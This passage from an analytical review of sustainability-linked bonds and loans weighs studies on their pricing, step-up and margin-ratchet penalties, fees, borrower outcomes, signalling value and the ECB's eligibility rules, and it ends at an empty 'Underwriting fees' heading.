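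Berrada and colleagues could calculate the level for 146 bonds. Of these, 36% had a level above 1 and so were overpriced, while 53% had a level below 0, meaning that investors paid less for them than for a bond with no step-up. About one in nine fell between 0 and 1, where a sensible price should lie. The average level was −0.78, so the average linked bond was underpriced.

Much of this scatter must come from the benchmark. Berrada and colleagues value each bond with a yield curve for its sector, currency and rating, but companies with the same rating can pay quite different yields. For General Mills' bond, an error of just 13 bp in the benchmark yield would change the mispricing level by a full point. That makes the 36% hard to trust, though the measure is still somewhat informative. Bonds with a high level at the sale lost value afterwards. A level one standard deviation higher was associated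 with a return about 0.56 percentage points lower over the next 20 trading days, and the result holds after controlling for rating, coupon, maturity and industry.

That fall is small compared with the mispricing that the measure implies. For a bond with the average penalty, one standard deviation in the level corresponds to roughly $7 per $100. If buyers had really overpaid by that much, the $0.56 fall would have corrected less than a tenth of it. The apparent mispricing is therefore probably mostly error, with a modest amount of real overpricing.

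Whatever bondholders overpay goes to the company, and so to its shareholders. Berrada and colleagues looked for this in share prices around 99 bond sales. When a bond was both more overpriced and larger relative to the company, the company's shares did better over the following five days. Shares gained about 0.9% more when the bond was one standard deviation higher on both measures. The pattern did not appear in the days before the sale, which supports the link to the sale. For most issuers, though, the transfer would be too small to notice. The median bond equals 2.7% of the company's market value, so even a 2% overpricing would add only about 0.05% to the value of the shares.

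### Whether a larger penalty earns a larger discount

Several of the studies find no link between the size of a bond's step-up and its starting yield, though a larger step-up should mean a lower yield if investors price it sensibly. In the most recent study, Long and colleagues report that linked bonds with a step-up clause sell at lower spreads than linked bonds without one, but that the size of the step-up makes no clear difference. Kölbel and Lambillon also find no significant effect of size, nor do Kocyigit and colleagues. This might suggest that investors check whether a bond has a penalty but ignore its size.

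The evidence that investors ignore the step-up is weaker than it looks, because the expected effect on yields is tiny. If the issuer has a 30% chance of missing its target, each extra basis point (bp) of time-weighted step-up should lower the yield by 0.3 bp. Kölbel and Lambillon's estimates of this effect range from a fall of 1.2 bp to a rise of 0.1 bp, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.9, so their data are about as consistent with investors pricing the step-up sensibly as with investors ignoring it.

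The same problem is harder for Long and colleagues, who compare linked bonds with one another in a sample where spreads have a standard deviation of more than 300 bp. Raising a step-up by 10 bp for the last third of a bond's life should change its spread by only about 1 bp. Riskier companies may also offer larger step-ups, as the banker Gordon Kingsley recommends, and their higher spreads would then mask the effect. The finding about the presence of a step-up may reflect what kind of company agrees to one, rather than the step-up itself, because an effect big enough to show up in such varied data is probably larger than the few basis points the clause is worth.

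Feldhütter and colleagues, whose same-day comparisons contain much less noise, do find that the size of the penalty matters. In their data, each extra dollar of maximum penalty raises the bond's price by $1.07 to $1.20. But if the issuer has at most a 39% chance of missing its target, an extra dollar of penalty should add no more than $0.39. So investors probably notice the size of the penalty, but the estimate doesn't show that they price it correctly.

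Whether investors price the size of the step-up matters for anyone who wants tougher penalties. If they ignore it, an issuer that doubles its step-up doubles its possible loss and gets nothing in return. If they accept a lower yield at issue in return for a larger step-up, a company confident of meeting its target should be happy to offer one.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Linked bonds | Compared with | Yield discount |
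|---|---|---|---|
| Kölbel and Lambillon | 145, sold 2019 to mid-2022 | Same issuer's bond, sold about 17 months earlier on average | 9 bp; 21.5 bp with controls |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 90, sold 2021 to 2023 | Same issuer's bond, sold about 17 months earlier on average | 8 bp; 13 to 30 bp with controls |
| Gonzalez-Ramirez and Wald | 325, sold 2019 to 2023 | Mostly other companies' bonds | 29 to 46 bp with controls |
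| Berrada and colleagues | 146, sold 2018 to early 2022 | Yield curve for the same sector, currency and rating | None for the average bond |
| Feldhütter and colleagues | 75, traded 2020 to early 2024 | Same issuer's bonds on the same day | About 12 bp in total, or none with trading controls; 1 to 2 bp for the label |

The 12 bp in the last row is the $0.58 price premium converted into yield, at the rate implied by Feldhütter and colleagues' figures for the label. It is close to the 8 and 9 bp that the other two same-issuer studies find before adding controls. The raw results agree fairly well, and the dispute is mostly about how the adjustments change them.

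Berrada and colleagues criticise Kölbel and Lambillon for not subtracting the expected step-up, which they say can create the "illusion" of a sustainability discount. They are right in principle, but the correction is small. If the chance of missing the target is between 14% and 39%, the expected step-up on Kölbel and Lambillon's average bond is worth 1.5 to 4 bp. Subtracting this from the raw discount of 9 bp leaves 5 to 7.5 bp, which is within sampling error of a label discount of 1 to 2 bp. The discount estimated with controls is 21.5 bp, and subtracting the step-up still leaves at least 17 bp, too much for sampling error to explain the difference from 1 to 2 bp. The criticism does not affect the free-lunch calculation, because Kölbel and Lambillon deduct the whole penalty there.

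The choice of market could explain the remaining gap. The issuer's cost depends on the price at the sale, but Feldhütter and colleagues observe only later prices. If buyers overpaid at the sale and the price then dropped, the issuer would keep a gain that doesn't appear in those later prices. However, Berrada and colleagues find that the average linked bond lost only 0.07% in its first 20 trading days, whereas correcting an overpayment of 17 bp in yield would have cost buyers more than 1%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they don't adjust the returns for movements in the wider market, but it suggests that issuers didn't get a large discount that existed only on the day of sale.

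Investors' enthusiasm in 2021 is another possible explanation, since 91 of Kölbel and Lambillon's 145 pairs date from that year. But Feldhütter and colleagues' monthly estimates of the label discount stay small throughout the period they studied.

The remaining issue is how the bonds were matched. Feldhütter and colleagues point out that the ordinary bonds in Kölbel and Lambillon's pairs have an average sale date of March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets, while the linked bonds have an average date of September 2021, when markets were much calmer. Few of the ordinary bonds may have been sold in March 2020 itself, but a benchmark from a bad market would make later bonds look cheaper to issue. Controls for general credit conditions can't fully correct this, because they miss changes in how investors saw each company. The same-day comparison is more reliable, and its label discount of 1 to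 2 bp is the best available estimate, though it comes from few bonds.

None of these studies compares bonds sold after 2023 with ordinary debt. The discount disappeared after 2021 in both sets of same-issuer pairs, and issuance has fallen. These changes give little reason to expect a larger discount today.

General Mills sold its bond in October 2021, near the peak. If the bond's yield was lower by the 31 bp that Kölbel and Lambillon estimate for that year, the company will save $15.5 million over ten years, more than twice its maximum penalty. If investors instead accepted 4 bp less for a 30% chance that the company would miss its target and 1.2 bp less for the label, it will save about $2.7 million. The second figure is more plausible. The company met its target, so it keeps the full saving and owes no penalty, but the label accounts for only about $59,000 a year of that saving, compared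 with $11.25 million in annual interest.

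## Loan margin ratchets: their size, cost and effect on borrowers

A missed target usually costs a company less on a loan than on a bond. Most ratchets that borrowers have disclosed change the margin by 10 bp or less, and many apply to credit lines that the company hardly uses. Borrowers also pay fees to obtain these loans, and the fees may well exceed the most a ratchet can save them.

### The size of the ratchet

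The packaging company Crown Holdings signed a loan in 2019 whose margin depends on its score from the rating firm Sustainalytics. The score measures how well Crown manages environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the terms. The margin falls by 2.5 bp if the score reaches 45 and by 5 bp if it reaches 50. It rises by 2.5 bp if the score drops below 30 and by 5 bp if it drops to 25 or lower. Crown's score could therefore fall from 44 to 30 without raising the margin.

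The German engineering firm Dürr agreed to an even smaller ratchet in the same year, on a €750 million loan. Its score from another rating firm, EcoVadis, was 55. The interest rate would fall by 2 bp if the score rose 7 points to 62, but would rise by 2 bp only if the score fell 15 points to 40.

Reorg (2023), a firm that analyzes debt contracts, reviewed Europe's 2022 leveraged loans (loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt) and found that half had a sustainability ratchet. The total adjustment had settled at 7.5 to 10 bp in either direction. Borrowers most often chose three indicators, so each one typically moved the margin by about 2.5 to 3.3 bp. The maximum penalty on General Mills' credit line, 10 bp, is at the top of the range for total adjustments.

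Ordinary loans often contain a ratchet too, tied to the borrower's credit rating. Under a credit line HP signed in 2020, a one-notch downgrade from A− to BBB+ would raise the margin by 12.5 bp, five times one step in Crown's loan. A loan to the American utility CMS Energy contains both kinds of ratchet, which makes for a cleaner comparison. According to Kleymenova, Li and Li (2025), in *Financial Innovation via Sustainable Lending*, one step costs CMS 2.5 bp when it depends on how much of its energy is sustainable and 12.5 bp when it depends on the credit rating. They also cite averages from larger samples of 4.8 bp a step for sustainability ratchets and 14 to 16 bp for ordinary ratchets.

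As with bonds, a downgrade justifies a larger adjustment than a missed target does. But CMS accepted a 12.5 bp step in the same document, so fear of a larger adjustment can't be the only reason the sustainability step is so small.

### One-way and two-way ratchets

Nearly all the loans in Reorg's review had two-way ratchets, with both a reward and a penalty. One loan offered only a margin reduction. Covanta, an American waste-to-energy company, agreed to a loan with no reward and a penalty of 12.5 bp if it fails to process enough waste sustainably by a set date. This resembles a bond step-up, and the penalty is unusually large for a loan.

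A two-way ratchet doubles the money that depends on the target, compared with a penalty-only ratchet of the same size. If the margin moves 5 bp either way, a borrower that meets its target pays 10 bp less than if it had missed. With a 5 bp penalty and no reward, the difference is 5 bp.

However, most borrowers can expect to save money with a two-way ratchet. If the margin moves by 5 bp either way, a company with an 80% chance of meeting its target should expect to save 3 bp a year (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5). Feldhütter and colleagues put the chance of missing a bond target at 14% to 39%. If loan targets are about as hard, the expected saving is between 1 and 4 bp a year. The bank gives up this money on average, so it has a reason to recover it through the starting margin or the fees.

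The contracts give borrowers some ways to avoid the penalty. In 2022, only 62% of the loans that Reorg reviewed raised the margin when the borrower failed to deliver its sustainability report, down from 74% a year earlier. More than two thirds let the borrower and a majority of lenders change the indicators or targets after a significant event. If the two sides can't agree, typically within 45 days, the ratchet usually lapses. The borrower then loses its possible reward, but a company on course to miss its targets also avoids the penalty.

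### How little borrowers disclose

The borrowers in these examples are unusually open about their loan terms. Kim and colleagues searched a loan database, press coverage, annual reports and sustainability reports for the terms of 1,831 sustainability-linked loans from 2016 to 2021, worth $989 billion. For 37% of the loans, they found no public information about a measurable indicator or how it affected the interest rate. For example, the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom reported that the margin on a CHF 1 billion credit line depended on defined sustainability targets, but did not disclose the targets.

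Kim and colleagues call these loans "low-transparency" and the rest "high-transparency", though a loan needs to name only one measurable indicator to count as high-transparency. Only 34% of the high-transparency loans have a published target, 22% a published reward and 15% a published penalty. Fewer than one in ten of all the loans therefore have a published penalty.

Companies with demanding terms have more reason to publish them, so undisclosed ratchets could be smaller than disclosed ones, and estimates based on disclosed ratchets could overstate the typical size. Reorg's figures are less prone to this bias because they come from the contracts themselves, but they cover only European companies with a lot of debt.

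### What the ratchet is worth in money

Suppose a company has drawn $500 million of a $1 billion revolving credit facility with a 5 bp ratchet. The ratchet changes its annual interest by $250,000 ($500 million × 0.0005). Missing its target in every year of a five-year loan would cost the company $1.25 million in total. General Mills would have paid that much extra every year if it had missed the target on its $500 million bond.

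If the company draws nothing, the ratchet affects its costs only by changing the fee for keeping the line open. In Europe this fee is usually a percentage of the margin. If it is 35%, a 5 bp change in the margin changes the fee by 1.75 bp, or $175,000 a year on the undrawn $1 billion. American contracts sometimes adjust the fee separately. The technology company Trimble has a loan whose margin can change by up to 5 bp and whose facility fee can change by up to 1 bp. A borrower pays a facility fee on the entire line, whether or not it draws.

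Most companies with linked credit lines seem to draw far less than half. Kim and colleagues have data on drawing for some of the borrowers in their sample. In the three years before the linked loan, high-transparency borrowers had drawn 17% of their credit lines on average, against 22% for similar companies without such loans. Low-transparency borrowers had drawn only 9%, against 23% for their matches. On a $1 billion line, the yearly effect of the ratchet would be:

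| Share of the line drawn | 5 bp on the margin only | 5 bp on the margin and 1 bp on the facility fee |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 17% | $85,000 | $185,000 |
| 9% | $45,000 | $145,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $100,000 |

Kim and colleagues read the low figure of 9% as a sign of greenwashing, because a company that hardly uses its credit line gets the label without exposing itself to the penalty. The pattern fits that reading but doesn't prove intent. These companies drew little before they had a linked loan, and their drawing did not change significantly afterwards. Many probably keep a credit line for emergencies and accepted the sustainability clause because it cost them almost nothing. The low-transparency group also has only 76 observations.

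### What borrowers pay in fees

The usual measure of a loan's price is the all-in spread, which adds the margin to any annual fee on the money the company has drawn. It leaves out one-off charges such as the fee for arranging the loan. Kim and colleagues therefore also calculate a total cost of borrowing, using a method that Berg, Saunders and Steffen published in 2016.

The total cost of a loan includes every fee and is measured in basis points a year. A one-off fee is spread over the life of the loan, so a 50 bp fee at signing adds about 10 bp a year to a five-year loan. For a credit line, the total cost includes a weighted average of the margin on the part the company is likely to draw and the fee on the part it is likely to leave undrawn. This gives a cost per dollar of the whole line, whereas a ratchet usually applies only to the dollars drawn.

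Linked loans have about the same all-in spread as ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues matched each linked loan with an ordinary loan of similar size from the same country, industry and year, and found differences of −0.3 bp for high-transparency loans and 1.7 bp for low-transparency ones, neither statistically significant. But the linked loans' total cost was higher, by 8 bp in the high-transparency group and 16 bp in the low-transparency group, so the extra cost must come mainly from fees.

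The paper's introduction gives the extra cost as up to 18 bp compared with matched loans, but that figure comes from a regression on unmatched loans. The 16 bp estimate from matched loans has a standard error of 9 bp, so it is only weak evidence of a difference. The 8 bp estimate is stronger evidence, with a standard error of 3.5 bp.

In the earlier example of a $1 billion line, an extra 8 bp on the whole line costs the company $800,000 a year. If it has drawn half and meets its target, a 5 bp ratchet saves it $250,000, leaving it $550,000 a year worse off than with an ordinary loan. A company that understood these numbers would not sign just to get the lower margin, so either it wants something else from the loan or the 8 bp estimate is too high.

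The 8 bp estimate has a statistical range of about 1 to 15 bp, and at the bottom of that range a successful borrower would come out slightly ahead. Fee data are also available for only about a fifth of the loans in the full sample, and these loans may not be typical.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the higher fees pay for the extra work of setting and monitoring targets. One of the banks often acts as a sustainability agent, helping the borrower choose its indicators and tracking the results. Larger lending groups may also raise the fees. Linked loans had 5.2 lead banks on average, against 3.9 for comparable loans, and a larger group could cost more to organize even without a sustainability clause.

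### Why some studies find cheaper loans

Other studies disagree about the price, with some finding it higher and others lower. *Carbon Risk in Loan Pricing* (Dong, Hengge and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds a clear discount in the United States, where green and sustainability-linked loans had all-in spreads about 11 bp lower than ordinary loans. It compares loans that the same bank arranged in the same quarter, and controls for the borrower's probability of default.

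The discount shrinks as the borrower's emissions rise. A company with higher emissions per dollar of revenue than 90% of borrowers gets a discount of 7 bp. By the same estimates, a utility with average emissions for its industry would pay about 4 bp more than for an ordinary loan.

Part of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues comes from the measure, since the all-in spread leaves out one-off fees. If a bank lowered the margin but charged a larger arrangement fee, the loan would look cheaper on the all-in spread than on a measure that includes the fee. The measure can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Kim and colleagues find no discount on the all-in spread either.

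A better explanation may be that Dong and colleagues grouped green loans with linked loans. They note that Kim and colleagues found lower spreads on green loans but no significant difference for linked loans. Green loans could therefore account for much of the 11 bp.

The discount may also reflect the company rather than the loan. In a separate regression, Dong and colleagues find that companies with an emissions target pay spreads up to 22 bp lower, whatever kind of loan they take. Companies that sign green or linked loans are likely to have such targets, and the 11 bp estimate does not control for them. The estimate is also based on few loans, as only about 1% of the sample, probably around a hundred loans, were green or linked.

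Kleymenova and colleagues, who cover 3,400 linked loans from 2017 to 2022, also say these loans are typically cheaper than conventional ones. Dong and Lu's *Why Banks Issue Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2025) instead finds that banks charged higher margins on linked loans than on others in 1,103 deals from the same years.

| Study | Loans | What the price includes | Linked loans compared with ordinary ones |
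|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Worldwide, 2016 to 2021 | Margin and annual fees | No significant difference |
| Kim and colleagues | Worldwide, 2016 to 2021 | Margin and all fees | 8 to 16 bp higher when matched |
| Dong and colleagues | United States, 2010 to 2023; green and linked together | Margin and annual fees | 11 bp lower; 7 bp for high emitters |
| Dong and Lu | Worldwide, 2017 to 2022 | Margin | Higher |

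Kim and colleagues' total cost measure is the most useful of these for a borrower, because a company pays the arrangement fee as well as the interest. None of the results is strong evidence that a company saves money by adding a sustainability ratchet to a loan it would have taken anyway. The label discount on bonds is only 1 to 2 bp, so a small discount on loans would not be surprising, but the fees could easily cancel it out.

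### Safer borrowers and the banks' own motives

A linked loan can also look cheap because banks offer it to companies that would have borrowed cheaply anyway. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023, revised March 2026) tests this by comparing companies that took linked loans between 2016 and 2024 with companies from the same country and industry that took an ordinary loan in the same year. A company was 0.8 percentage points more likely to have a linked loan for each additional notch in its S&P credit rating. Linked borrowers also had a lower estimated probability of default over every period from three months to five years.

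Borrowers with sustainability-linked loans defaulted less often during the life of the loan, by about 3 percentage points, but they were safer from the start. When Du and colleagues control for the credit rating three months before the loan, the difference falls to between 0.1 and 1.4 points and is no longer significant. The lower default rate is therefore weak evidence that the sustainability terms made them better-run companies.

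Du and colleagues also question whether these loans change behavior at all. Their default results don't answer that, because a company could halve its emissions without becoming any less likely to default. The results do show why a simple comparison of prices is misleading. They also matter for Kim and colleagues' cost estimate, which controls for whether a borrower has a credit rating but not for how good the rating is. The linked borrowers paid about the same spreads as their matches. If they were safer, they should have paid less, so the true extra cost of a linked loan may be higher than the estimate.

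These loans may have helped banks attract depositors for a time, which would give banks a reason to offer them. Du and colleagues compare banks that arranged linked loans with others that lent in the same country and year, from three years before the loan to three years after. Among banks that arranged linked loans in 2016 and 2017, yearly deposit growth rose by 5.9 percentage points relative to the other banks. Extending the sample to 2020 reduces the gain to 2.6 points, and extending it to 2024 turns the gain into a relative decline of 2.0 points.

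Du and colleagues think that depositors first saw linked loans as a sign of commitment and later came to suspect greenwashing. The timing fits the decline in linked loans, which fell from 9.75% of corporate lending in 2021 to 3.76% in 2024. But few depositors can know which loans their bank has arranged for other companies. The banks that arranged linked loans were also about three times as large as the comparison banks by market value. The pandemic and the later rise in interest rates may have affected deposits at large banks differently from those at smaller banks, and controlling for the year would not remove that difference.

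The case that banks use linked loans to win corporate clients is more convincing. Kleymenova and colleagues find that a bank that leads a linked loan in a foreign country gains a larger share of that country's loan market the following year, partly by attracting new borrowers. They find no significant effect on the profitability of the bank's lending as a whole. A bank with this motive has little reason to insist on a large penalty, since a rival could offer the same label on easier terms.

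### What borrowers do after signing

If a ratchet works as an incentive, borrowers should improve after they sign. Kim and colleagues test this with ESG scores from the data company LSEG, which run from 0 to 100. Their main sample has 451 linked borrowers and about 20,000 other companies, and their regressions compare each borrower with its own earlier record.

Borrowers with sustainability-linked loans began with scores about 9 points higher than those of comparable companies. After the loan, the high-transparency borrowers kept their lead but did not extend it, while the scores of low-transparency borrowers fell by 1.5 to 3 points relative to the other companies. When Kim and colleagues instead matched each borrower with a similar company, the high-transparency group gained 1.6 points and the low-transparency group lost 1.8.

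ESG scores partly reward disclosure, so secretive companies could lose points without treating the environment any worse, which makes emissions a better test. Relative to their matches, low-transparency borrowers' direct greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue rose by about 29%. High-transparency borrowers' emissions rose by about 13% on the same measure, which is not statistically significant, so the small gain in their ESG scores did not come with lower emissions.

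Kim and colleagues conclude that borrowers that publish their targets use the loans to certify a good record they already had, while those that don't use them for greenwashing. Neither group cut its emissions, which is fairly good evidence against a strong incentive effect. The greenwashing explanation is less certain, because companies that expect their record to worsen may avoid publishing targets, in which case the loan did not cause the decline. However, the two groups had almost identical scores before the loan, so the later difference is not just due to one group starting unusually high and falling back to normal.

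One result suggests that some borrowers do care about the ratchet. About a quarter of the credit lines in the study were renegotiated before they matured. High-transparency borrowers were 6.3 percentage points less likely to renegotiate for each standard deviation of improvement in their ESG scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that these companies were content with the lower margin they had earned. That is possible, but a saving of $85,000 or $250,000 a year seems a weak reason to keep a billion-dollar credit line unchanged. Companies with improving scores may also have been doing well in other ways and had less need for new terms.

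Other studies also mostly find little improvement on average. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), cited by Kim and colleagues, found no improvement in ESG performance even after loans with identifiable indicators. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) followed borrowers for up to three years after loans signed between 2018 and 2022. Its emissions sample has 196 linked loans, 30 green loans and 3,633 ordinary ones. The emissions of borrowers with linked loans did not change significantly in any of the three years.

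Their results for environmental scores are more encouraging. After three years, borrowers whose loans had clear and measurable indicators scored about 8 points higher than other linked borrowers and about 7 points higher than companies with ordinary loans. In a smaller matched sample, they scored about 12 points higher than ordinary borrowers. This is the best recent evidence that a well-written linked loan is associated with improvement.

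It has two weaknesses. Only 44 of the loans met the standard for clear indicators, and those borrowers' emissions fell no more than anyone else's. The regressions also compare different companies rather than tracking changes within each one, so a lasting difference between companies could look like an effect of the loan. Kim and colleagues, whose method is stronger in this respect, find a gain of at most 1.6 points for open borrowers.

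de Novellis and colleagues do find large falls in emissions after green loans, especially in the second and third years. A green loan is tied to a green project, as a green bond is, so it makes sense that emissions would fall once the project is running. But 30 loans are very few, and the study measures total tonnes, so a handful of big polluters could produce the result. Some of the companies had probably decided on the project before they looked for a loan.

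A few studies report real improvements after companies take out linked loans. Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova find that European borrowers' ESG performance rose, and Carrizosa and Ghosh find that some contract designs are associated with progress while others look superficial. Dong and Lu find that borrowers' profitability improves as banks issue more linked loans, though Du and colleagues' results suggest that this could be because the loans go to stronger companies.

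Differences in samples and measures help explain these conflicting results. Europe has stricter sustainability reporting than most places, which may push companies to improve regardless of what their loans require. ESG scores can rise because a company reports more, even if its emissions don't change. Averages also depend on the sample's mix of open and secretive borrowers. Kim and colleagues think this mix explains much of the conflict, and it probably explains some of it. The two studies here that measure emissions directly, by Kim and colleagues and by de Novellis and colleagues, find no reduction after linked loans.

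### How shareholders respond

If the ratchet is worth so little and the fees are so high, borrowers may benefit in ways outside the loan itself. Kim and colleagues studied share prices around 814 announcements of linked loans, adjusting for the world stock market. From the day before the announcement to five days after, the shares of high-transparency borrowers rose by 0.45% and those of low-transparency borrowers fell by 0.92%.

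Some of this could be a reaction to news of any loan, so Kim and colleagues also compare the announcements with those of similar ordinary loans. High-transparency linked loans did about 0.6 percentage points better than ordinary ones over the same days, and low-transparency linked loans did about 0.9 points worse. The difference between the two kinds of linked loan is statistically significant, but the 0.9-point shortfall is not, and Kim and colleagues do not test the 0.6-point gain.

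Timing is also a problem, because Kim and colleagues classify a loan as high-transparency partly from annual and sustainability reports, which companies often publish months after announcing the loan. Investors could not have reacted to details that were not yet public. They may instead have reacted to the kind of company that tends to be open, or to other news such companies released with the loan.

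For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.45% rise in its share price is worth $45 million. That is 180 times what a 5 bp ratchet on a half-drawn $1 billion line can cost or save it in a year. Even if the loan caused only a small part of the rise, that part would matter more to the company than the change in its interest rate.

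## What issuers gain from signalling and access to investors

A label discount worth $59,000 a year gives a company little reason to negotiate a target, pay for an outside opinion and report to bondholders for years. The company might still issue a sustainability-linked bond to show that it is serious about cutting emissions, or to reach investors who would not buy its ordinary debt. Either gain could be much larger than the discount, but both are harder to measure.

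### When a step-up works as a signal

Any company can announce that it will cut its emissions, so the promise is a credible signal to investors only if it would be too expensive for a company that doesn't intend to keep it. A step-up can make the promise more expensive for such a company than for a committed one, because a company that makes less effort is more likely to have to pay the step-up.

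Suppose investors cannot tell the two kinds of company apart. Each company compares its expected penalty with everything it gains from the label, including a lower yield, a better reputation and new investors. Only the committed company issues if:

committed company's chance of a miss × maximum penalty < gain from the label < uncommitted company's chance of a miss × maximum penalty

General Mills' bond, for example, has a maximum penalty of $6.875 million. If the committed company has a 14% chance of missing the target and the uncommitted one has a 39% chance, their expected penalties are $0.96 million and $2.68 million. Those probabilities are the two ends of Feldhütter and colleagues' range. The comparison leaves out the cost of cutting emissions because the committed company would pay it anyway.

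| Gain from the label over ten years | Committed company's net gain | Uncommitted company's net gain | Who issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | −$0.5 million | −$2.2 million | Neither |
| $1.5 million | $0.5 million | −$1.2 million | Committed only |
| $4 million | $3.0 million | $1.3 million | Both |
| $15.5 million | $14.5 million | $12.8 million | Both |

The bond works as a signal only if the issuer's gain is worth between about 2 and 5 basis points a year. The more plausible estimate of General Mills' yield saving, $2.7 million, is at the top of that range even without any gain from reputation or access to investors. The larger estimate, $15.5 million, would give even a company that was certain to miss its target a reason to issue the bond.

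With a gain of $4 million and the same dates, a larger step-up, between about 37 and 104 bp, would attract the committed company and keep the other out. Few issuers offer that much. Lefournier (2023) calls this a structural design flaw and argues that a significant step-up suits neither the issuer nor the investors. But in this example, a company with a 14% chance of a miss could offer 50 bp and still expect a large net gain. The scarcity of large step-ups therefore suggests that issuers are less confident than they sound, or that they see little to gain from standing out.

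Raising the step-up is much less effective when the target is easy. If the uncommitted company has only a 5% chance of missing it, the maximum penalty would have to exceed $80 million, or 16% of the principal, for the expected penalty to outweigh a $4 million gain.

### A signal that costs the issuer money

Berrada and colleagues instead assume in their model that the penalty is large enough to make every issuer invest in meeting its target, so the cost of the signal is the investment rather than the penalty. In the model, investors who care about the environment pay more for the bond because the investment makes the issuer more likely to meet its target.

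In the paper's example, the investment raises the chance of meeting the target from 20% to 80%, and the interest rate is 5%. If investors value success at $1 million, they will pay an extra $571,000 for the bond (0.6 × $1 million ÷ 1.05). An investment of $400,000 then leaves the issuer $171,000 better off, so every company has a reason to issue. An investment of $800,000 leaves it $229,000 worse off, so only a company that values proving its commitment will issue. The bond therefore distinguishes committed companies from others only when the investment costs more than the extra amount investors pay.

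A yield discount therefore can't show whether a bond is a real signal. The extra discount of about 30 bp on a company's first linked bond may reward commitment, as Kölbel and Lambillon believe, but checking this would require knowing what the company spent to earn it. Berrada and colleagues recommend that issuers publish that cost in the prospectus.

In the model, it does no harm if every company issues sustainability-linked debt, because the penalty is assumed to be large enough to make every issuer invest. If the penalty is too small, companies that issue only for the discount get the label without changing anything.

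### Whether investors can tell strong targets from weak ones

Investors could solve much of this problem themselves by paying more for bonds with demanding targets. In *Picking out "ESG-debt Lemons"* (2024), Aleszczyk and Loumioti tested whether they do. According to Berrada and colleagues, the paper finds that institutional investors don't distinguish between bonds with more and less sustainability impact, and generally overpay for bonds with unambitious targets.

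When buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons", they offer an average price, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Something similar could happen with these bonds, because at an average price issuers with easier targets gain more. Suppose investors price every bond on General Mills' terms as if the chance of a miss were 30%, and so pay about $2.1 million for the step-up. A company with an easy target and a 5% chance of a miss expects to pay back only $0.3 million and keeps the rest. A company with a demanding target and a 55% chance of a miss expects to pay back $3.8 million, so it expects to lose $1.7 million.

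This finding is compatible with Feldhütter and colleagues' evidence that prices respond to the size of the penalty. Investors can read the step-up in the bond's terms, but they need to know the company's plans to judge the target. Folker de Witte's *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (2026) makes the same point about the European market, where an issuer with a demanding target has no accepted measure to set itself apart from one with an easy target. The European Commission must report by 21 December 2026 on whether to regulate these bonds. De Witte thinks an official label is hard to justify for now, partly because its fixed cost would fall hardest on smaller issuers and partly because companies might move to private loans.

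Weak targets haven't kept issuers out of the market. InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working* (2024) reports the Climate Bonds Initiative's finding that more than 80% of 768 sustainability-linked bonds did not align with global climate goals. Investors bought all of them, though some issuers may have had to pay a higher yield.

Investors know about the problem. Sustainable Investor's *Investors Call Out Issuers on Gaming the Greenium* describes a survey of more than 170 European credit investors. Buyers of high-yield debt worried that companies were getting cheaper funding without having to meet their targets, and they objected in particular to bonds that the company can repay before the results are due.

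Investors may rely on the company's existing reputation instead. Berrada and colleagues find that issuers with better ESG ratings from the data firm MSCI sold their linked bonds at higher prices relative to the benchmark, although the relationship appears only after controlling for factors such as industry and currency. Well-rated companies may pay less than the benchmark on all their debt. But if the rating explains the price, investors learned little new from the bond. Du and colleagues find a similar pattern in loans in their paper, now titled *When Sustainability Is Selected, Not Induced* (2026).

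### Access to more investors

Some funds promise their clients sustainable investments, and a label may allow them to buy a company's bonds. Berrada and colleagues think that institutions' excess demand for sustainable assets explains part of the overpricing they find. But if that demand were large compared with the supply of bonds, it should have pushed the label discount well above 1 or 2 bp. A company may also value having extra buyers in case its usual investors stay away in a bad market, and an average yield wouldn't capture that benefit.

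Ordinary investors have a reason to buy too. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* points out that a sustainability-linked bond carries the same credit risk as a conventional one and pays extra if the company's sustainability plans go wrong. The label could therefore add buyers without driving many away.

Bankers often point to full order books as proof of demand. Enel's sale of €3.25 billion in June 2021, which Sustainable Investor credits with fuelling that year's surge, is a good example. Berrada and colleagues quote a press report on what is almost certainly this sale:

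| Maturity | Amount sold | Orders | Extra yield paid to attract buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | €1 billion | over €3.1 billion | 3 bp |
| June 2030 | €1.25 billion | over €3.6 billion | 5 to 10 bp |
| June 2036 | €1 billion | over €3.7 billion | 10 bp |

Investors ordered more than three times the amount on offer, yet Enel still paid them a concession, meaning a higher yield than its existing debt was trading at. The concession adds up to roughly €25 million over the life of the three bonds. Ordinary bonds also attract large order books, and investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it. Measuring the label's effect on demand would require the orders for a similar ordinary bond sold in the same week.

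### The European Central Bank's rules

Euro-area banks can borrow from the central bank by pledging bonds as collateral, which makes eligible bonds more useful to them. In September 2020, the ECB (2020) announced that it would accept sustainability-linked bonds from January 2021, as collateral and for its own purchase programmes. According to GlobalCapital's *ECB's green light for coupon step-ups to unleash SLB potential*, the decision exempted these bonds from an internal rule against buying bonds with step-up coupons. This removed a disadvantage but did not favour linked bonds over ordinary ones.

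The ECB's *FAQ on sustainability-linked bonds* lists the conditions for eligibility. The issuer must set a measurable environmental target for its own group, and an independent third party must check the result. A better ESG score doesn't count as a target. If a bond has several targets, every one must be environmental, so a single social target makes it ineligible. A bond tied to the safety of a company's products would also be ineligible for this reason.

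If the company misses its target, the coupon rises but the ECB continues to accept the bond, so the company loses none of this access. That is reasonable for a central bank, which mainly needs to know that the issuer will repay, but it means the eligibility rules do not make the signal more credible.

### Underwriting fees

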